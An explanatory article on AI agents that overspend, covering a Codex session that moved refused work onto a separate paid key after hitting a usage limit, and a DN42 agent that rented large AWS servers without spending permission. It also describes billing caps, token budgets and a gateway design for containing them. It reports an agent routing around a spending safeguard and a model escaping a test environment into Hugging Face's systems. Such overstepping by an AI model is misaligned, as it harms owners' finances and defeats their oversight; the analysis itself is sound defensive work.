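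The scripts already had sensible retry settings. By default, they tried each item at most three times and handled one item at a time. The options that dev112 quotes include a maximum reply length but no spending limit.

The tests for stuck agents would have found little wrong either. Each item was a different image or video, so a loop detector would have had few repeats to match. The session was apparently completing its batch, so it would have passed a progress check. It was doing work its owner wanted, so it wasn't in a runaway loop, but the owner hadn't agreed to the price.

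A usage limit can reduce total work only if the refused work is delayed or dropped. An agent with other credentials can move that work to another account, where the first limit doesn't apply. Engineers also build clients that switch to a backup provider, as in *ContinuityBench*. A programmer picks that backup and can estimate its cost in advance, whereas the agent in dev112's session made that choice during the run.

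An agent's ability to find another route is often useful. One person in the thread had watched Codex try several ways of connecting to GitHub when one was blocked, none of which cost money. Another person's model replaced Google Maps images with a provincial government's because Google's terms ruled out machine learning, and the user noticed only after a series of server errors. Both models were working around an obstacle, but the second changed something the user cared about.

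### A fault in the model or an unguarded key

Some commenters saw the session's behavior as a fault in the model. dev112 had used Anthropic's Claude Code for years and reported that it always asked before spending money or found a free method. That is only one person's experience, but it suggests a coding agent can be built to stop before spending money. Another reader pointed out that the limit message gave the model enough information to determine what had happened, and was annoyed that the model hadn't asked a person what to do.

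dev112 also compared the session with an incident on July 11, in which the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased one escaped from an OpenAI test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The comparison is weak evidence of a general fault. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit security flaws, while dev112's session was supposed to analyze pictures.

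Another reader said the model had used the tools and keys within its reach, and blamed the system for not separating access to a key from permission to spend money with it. dev112 agreed. A third reader held the user responsible for leaving live keys where an agent could find them, and dev112 accepted that too.

These readings are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. OpenAI could train the model to ask before it spends from a new account, or make Codex request approval. Readers suggested that the approval cover a fixed amount, since people tend to click through a plain yes-or-no question. dev112 replied that a prompt inside Codex wouldn't stop a separate script that could read a key.

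Restricting the key is more dependable because it works even when the model misbehaves. The owner can keep the key out of the project or run the agent under a separate user account that can't read the file containing it. Both options are awkward when the agent has to test an application that needs the key. A separate test key with a small spending cap would let the tests run and limit the loss.

dev112's own first step was cheaper. New instructions tell each agent not to use paid services and to stop when it reaches a limit. They might well have prevented this incident, but they depend on the model following them and on the owner thinking of every route that costs money. The July instructions had covered the website and missed the API.

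### Five large servers for a hobby network

An agent can also spend a lot in a few actions. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practice running the technology that connects large internet providers. On May 9, 2026, an agent asked DN42's administrators for help with registration so that it could index the network. In the request, reproduced in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), the agent explained that its instructions prevented it from writing code in shared projects. Its owner had set a deadline of the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire.

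DN42 members told the agent to read the registration guide and get its owner's permission. It later submitted a registration and planned a port scan, which probes machines to find which services they run. Scans are common on the network, but Lan Tian explains that members usually announce them first, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five servers with 48 processor cores each, along with load balancers and other services, to scan at 20 gigabits per second. Members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The owner shut the agent down after about a day, when the bill had reached $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

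More capacity could never have completed the scan. One of the address ranges the agent discussed, fd00::/8, contains 2¹²⁰ addresses. At 20 gigabits per second and 60 bytes per probe, probing each address once would take about 10²¹ years. The agent could scan only a small selection of them, and a cheap server could do that too.

InfoQ reports that the agent did repeat itself, reapplying its setup template several times and creating duplicates of the whole system. The bill works out at about $272 an hour, or $54 an hour for each of the original five servers. Such a server normally costs far less, so duplicates, extra services and network traffic probably made up much of the bill. DN42's members may also have raised it, since Lan Tian's account has sections on wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic and on trying to trap it with text designed to keep language models busy.

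Still, each server kept costing money after the agent started it. Like the background processes Ash left running, the servers would not stop until somebody turned them off.

The agent wouldn't write code in a shared project without the project owner's approval, yet it rented servers worth thousands of dollars with a key that had no spending restriction. Its instructions apparently covered writing code but not spending money, and dev112's instructions had the same gap.

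### Alerts, hard stops and automatic top-ups

dev112 had several controls in place before July 19:

| Control | What it applied to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription usage limit | Codex's own use of the model | The session stopped, but the API calls fell outside the limit |
| Alerts at 80% and 100% of $600 | Notifications only | dev112 found the charges on the billing dashboard |
| $600 spend limit | The organization's API spending | Spending reached $812.47 |
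| $600 monthly recharge cap | Automatic card payments | Three payments went through, for $329.25 in total |

The subscription limit is still useful against an ordinary loop. In a forum thread titled *GPT-5.6*, a user reported a Codex session that compacted its context 14 times in one minute. Over a longer period that included the session, the user logged about 9.31 billion tokens, 97.9% of them repeated text from the cache. On a fixed-price plan, a loop like that stops when the allowance runs out, unless the owner has agreed to buy more credits.

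For API accounts, OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls. A spend alert sends a notification but lets requests continue. A hard spend limit makes OpenAI refuse requests once an organization or project reaches its monthly cap. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed the cap because enforcement isn't instantaneous.

A $212 overrun on a $600 limit is more than slight. It may have happened because dev112's limit was not a hard one. In *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, users complained that OpenAI had turned its monthly cap into an alert without telling them. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes older wording that described the monthly budget as a soft threshold and said requests would continue past it. A user in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* found that the settings page still showed spending against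 an old limit that nobody could edit anymore. dev112 might have relied on a limit like that, but the post doesn't give enough detail to tell.

A working $600 hard limit would have blocked less than half of the session's $453 in spending. Without the session, the organization would have spent about $359 that month. Even if it had spent all of that by July 19, the session could still have used $241 before OpenAI refused its requests. The application would then have lost access too, because the limit covers the whole organization.

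A cap on a single project or key fits the problem better, because the scope of a limit determines who loses service, as it did with GitHub's rate limiter in April. If the agent's key had belonged to a separate project with a $50 limit, the scripts would have stopped after about 210 requests at the average price, and the application could have kept running. The scripts also had a Gemini key, so the owner would need a cap with Google too.

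A key can also limit which models its holder can use. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its keys and ran up $14,000 on Claude models in a day. The agency's application needed only Haiku, a cheaper model, but the keys worked with every model available. A key limited to Haiku would have been much less useful to the thieves.

Client software has to distinguish spend limits from rate limits. OpenAI returns a 429, the rate-limit code, when a hard spend limit takes effect. A rate limit may reset within a minute, while a monthly spend limit can stay in force for weeks. The error also includes a more specific code, such as `project_spend_limit_exceeded`. A client that checks only for the 429 could keep retrying until the end of the month, even if it implements backoff correctly.

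OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend* recommends planning a response to each spend alert and using rate limits to keep down the number of requests. A rate limit would have helped dev112 little, because the session averaged only 1.3 requests a minute over the day, which many applications exceed in normal use.

Prepaid credit can act as a spending cap because requests fail when the balance runs out, but automatic top-ups refill the balance before that happens. Suppose an account has $100 in credit and adds more whenever the balance is low, up to $600 a month. An agent could spend $700 before its requests failed. Without top-ups, it would stop at $100, but every other program on the account would stop too. A business could keep automatic top-ups for its application and give its agents a separate account with a fixed balance.

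### When the charges arrive late

A spending cap can act only on charges that the billing system has recorded. If an agent spends at a steady rate, it can overshoot the cap by roughly

overshoot = spending rate × delay.

InfoQ reports that AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours and that AWS's budget controls rely on the same data. At its average rate of $272 an hour, the DN42 agent could spend about $6,500 during a 24-hour delay, which is its entire bill. The ledger agent in Mandiant's report spent about $50,000 in under an hour, so it could have spent more than $8,000 during even a ten-minute delay.

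A user of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, described a much longer delay in *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*. The user gave a document of about 65,000 tokens to a preview of Deep Research Max, an agent that writes long research reports, and set a spending cap of €1. The run failed and the site showed no token use. The user raised the cap to €8 and got the same result on a second try, then deleted the chat and turned off the key for future use.

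Four days later, Google emailed to say it had paused the service because of the cap. The account was €138 overdue, and the billing page listed more than 26 million input tokens. Google's support staff agreed to a partial refund, but the user still had to pay about €18 on top of the €8 already in the account.

The user concluded that the agent had been rereading the document in a loop for 92 hours. The numbers are consistent with this, since 26 million tokens is 400 copies of the document, or about one every 14 minutes. They would also fit a few runs that each gathered a lot of other text. Google didn't publish a cause. Two other people in the thread reported similar runs that never finished, and one of them had paid for some of those runs.

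Whatever the agent was doing, the cap had no charges to act on until the fourth day. A time limit doesn't depend on charges. The user said Google's documentation gave the normal length of a run as 20 to 60 minutes. If Google had stopped every run after two hours, the bill would have been about €3, assuming the cost built up evenly. Deleting the chat should also have cancelled the work, but apparently it only hid the work from the user.

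On AWS, an owner can get an earlier warning from the activity log, which, according to InfoQ, records server launch requests within minutes. The owner can also give an agent its own account and forbid that account from renting large servers. AWS would then have refused the DN42 agent's request for the first 48-core machine. If the agent had looked for another route, it might have rented many small servers instead, so the owner would also need to cap their number.

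### Budgets fitted to each task

A monthly cap is too large to stop one bad task early. If an organization normally spends $500 a month and an agent's task should cost $2, the task can cost 50 times that much and still account for only $100 of the bill. A budget for each task can be much tighter.

OpenAI began adding such a budget to Codex in the summer of 2026. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (2026) describes a test version from August in which the main agent and all its sub-agents draw on one allowance. By default, the software counts each token the model writes as one and each uncached input token as a tenth:

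tokens charged = output + 0.1 × uncached input.

A call with 20,000 uncached input tokens and 2,000 output tokens therefore uses 4,000 of the budget, so a budget of 100,000 covers 25 such calls. As the balance falls, the software adds reminders to the model's context so that the model can finish the important work first. When the budget runs out, each agent completes its current response and stops.

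The count leaves out cached input. In the earlier cost example, rereading cached text accounted for about $26 of the $31 that 500 turns would cost on Fable 5.2, so a budget with these weights could miss much of the cost of a very long conversation. In the August version, a resumed session also started with a new budget, so a program that resumes sessions automatically could avoid the limit.

This budget wouldn't have stopped dev112's scripts either, because it counts only the model calls that Codex itself makes. If it had counted the scripts' calls, and none of their input had come from a cache, they would have used about 11.5 million tokens, or 115 times a budget of 100,000.

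Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose a stricter system against attackers who try to waste an agent's tokens. An attacker might plant a huge document for the agent to read or make a tool return the same error repeatedly. The system puts a trusted program, the host, in charge of the budget:

1. Before the run, the host divides the task into fixed subtasks. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't create new ones.
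2. The host gives each subtask its tokens once, when the agent is ready to start it.
3. A gateway handles every model and tool call. Before each model call, it reserves the most tokens that the call could use, and it refuses the call if the subtask can't afford them.
4. After the call, the gateway charges the actual use and returns the rest.
5. The host checks the result in a source such as a company's order records. It ignores the agent's own report that the work is finished.

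Suppose a subtask has a budget of 50,000 tokens and has used 38,000. Its next call has 9,000 tokens of input and could produce up to 4,000 of output. The gateway must reserve 13,000 tokens but only 12,000 remain, so it refuses the call, even if the model would have written just 500. This rule blocks some useful calls, but it also prevents several simultaneous calls from pushing the total over the limit, which can happen in Codex's softer version.

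The host sets the size of the budget from earlier successful runs:

B = (1 + ε) × max(Ŷ, q), rounded up.

Ŷ is the estimated need of a subtask, q is the most tokens its first call could use, and ε is a safety margin. If Ŷ is 40,000, q is 12,000 and ε is 0.25, the subtask gets 50,000 tokens. If the request exceeds a fixed ceiling or the tokens left for the run, the host refuses to start the subtask rather than silently giving it fewer tokens.

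To find Ŷ, the researchers take a typical need from past tasks and add an allowance for unusually demanding ones. To set the allowance, they estimate each past task's need from the others, rank the errors and choose one of the largest. With 99 past tasks and a 5% target for underestimates, they would use the 95th smallest error. They do not guarantee that new tasks will stay within the target.

They also count any task the agent failed to finish as an infinite error. With these settings, five failures among the 99 tasks would make the 95th error infinite, and the system couldn't set a budget. The system therefore needs past tasks that the agent completed reliably, so it suits processing orders much better than hunting for a rare software bug.

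Restarting an agent doesn't renew its budget. The host reserves a share of the run's tokens for recovery, such as 200,000 out of a million, and allows a fixed number of recovery attempts across the whole run. All subtasks share that pool, so a main agent can't indefinitely restart a sub-agent that has reached its limit. After repeated identical errors, the host allows another attempt only if it has new evidence that a retry is safe.

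Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested the system on ordinary workflows and on attacks. They report that it kept total token use within bounds, reduced the effect of the attacks and preserved the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. The design guarantees the bound if every call goes through the gateway and no call uses more tokens than the gateway reserved for it. The researchers assume both conditions, and the first requires the platform to hold all the keys.

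dev112's setup would have broken that condition. A gateway could have limited the session's own model calls, but the scripts had keys that worked without it. The owner would first have to remove those keys or replace them with ones that work only through the gateway.

The DN42 agent would have exposed another gap, because the system's budget counts tokens and a request to start five large servers uses very few. The gateway also limits the number and length of tool calls, but neither limit accounts for the price of a server that keeps running after the call ends. An operator could apply the same reserve-before-spending rule to money. Before starting a server, the gateway would reserve the cost of running it for a fixed period, such as 24 hours, then turn it off when the period ended unless somebody paid for more time.
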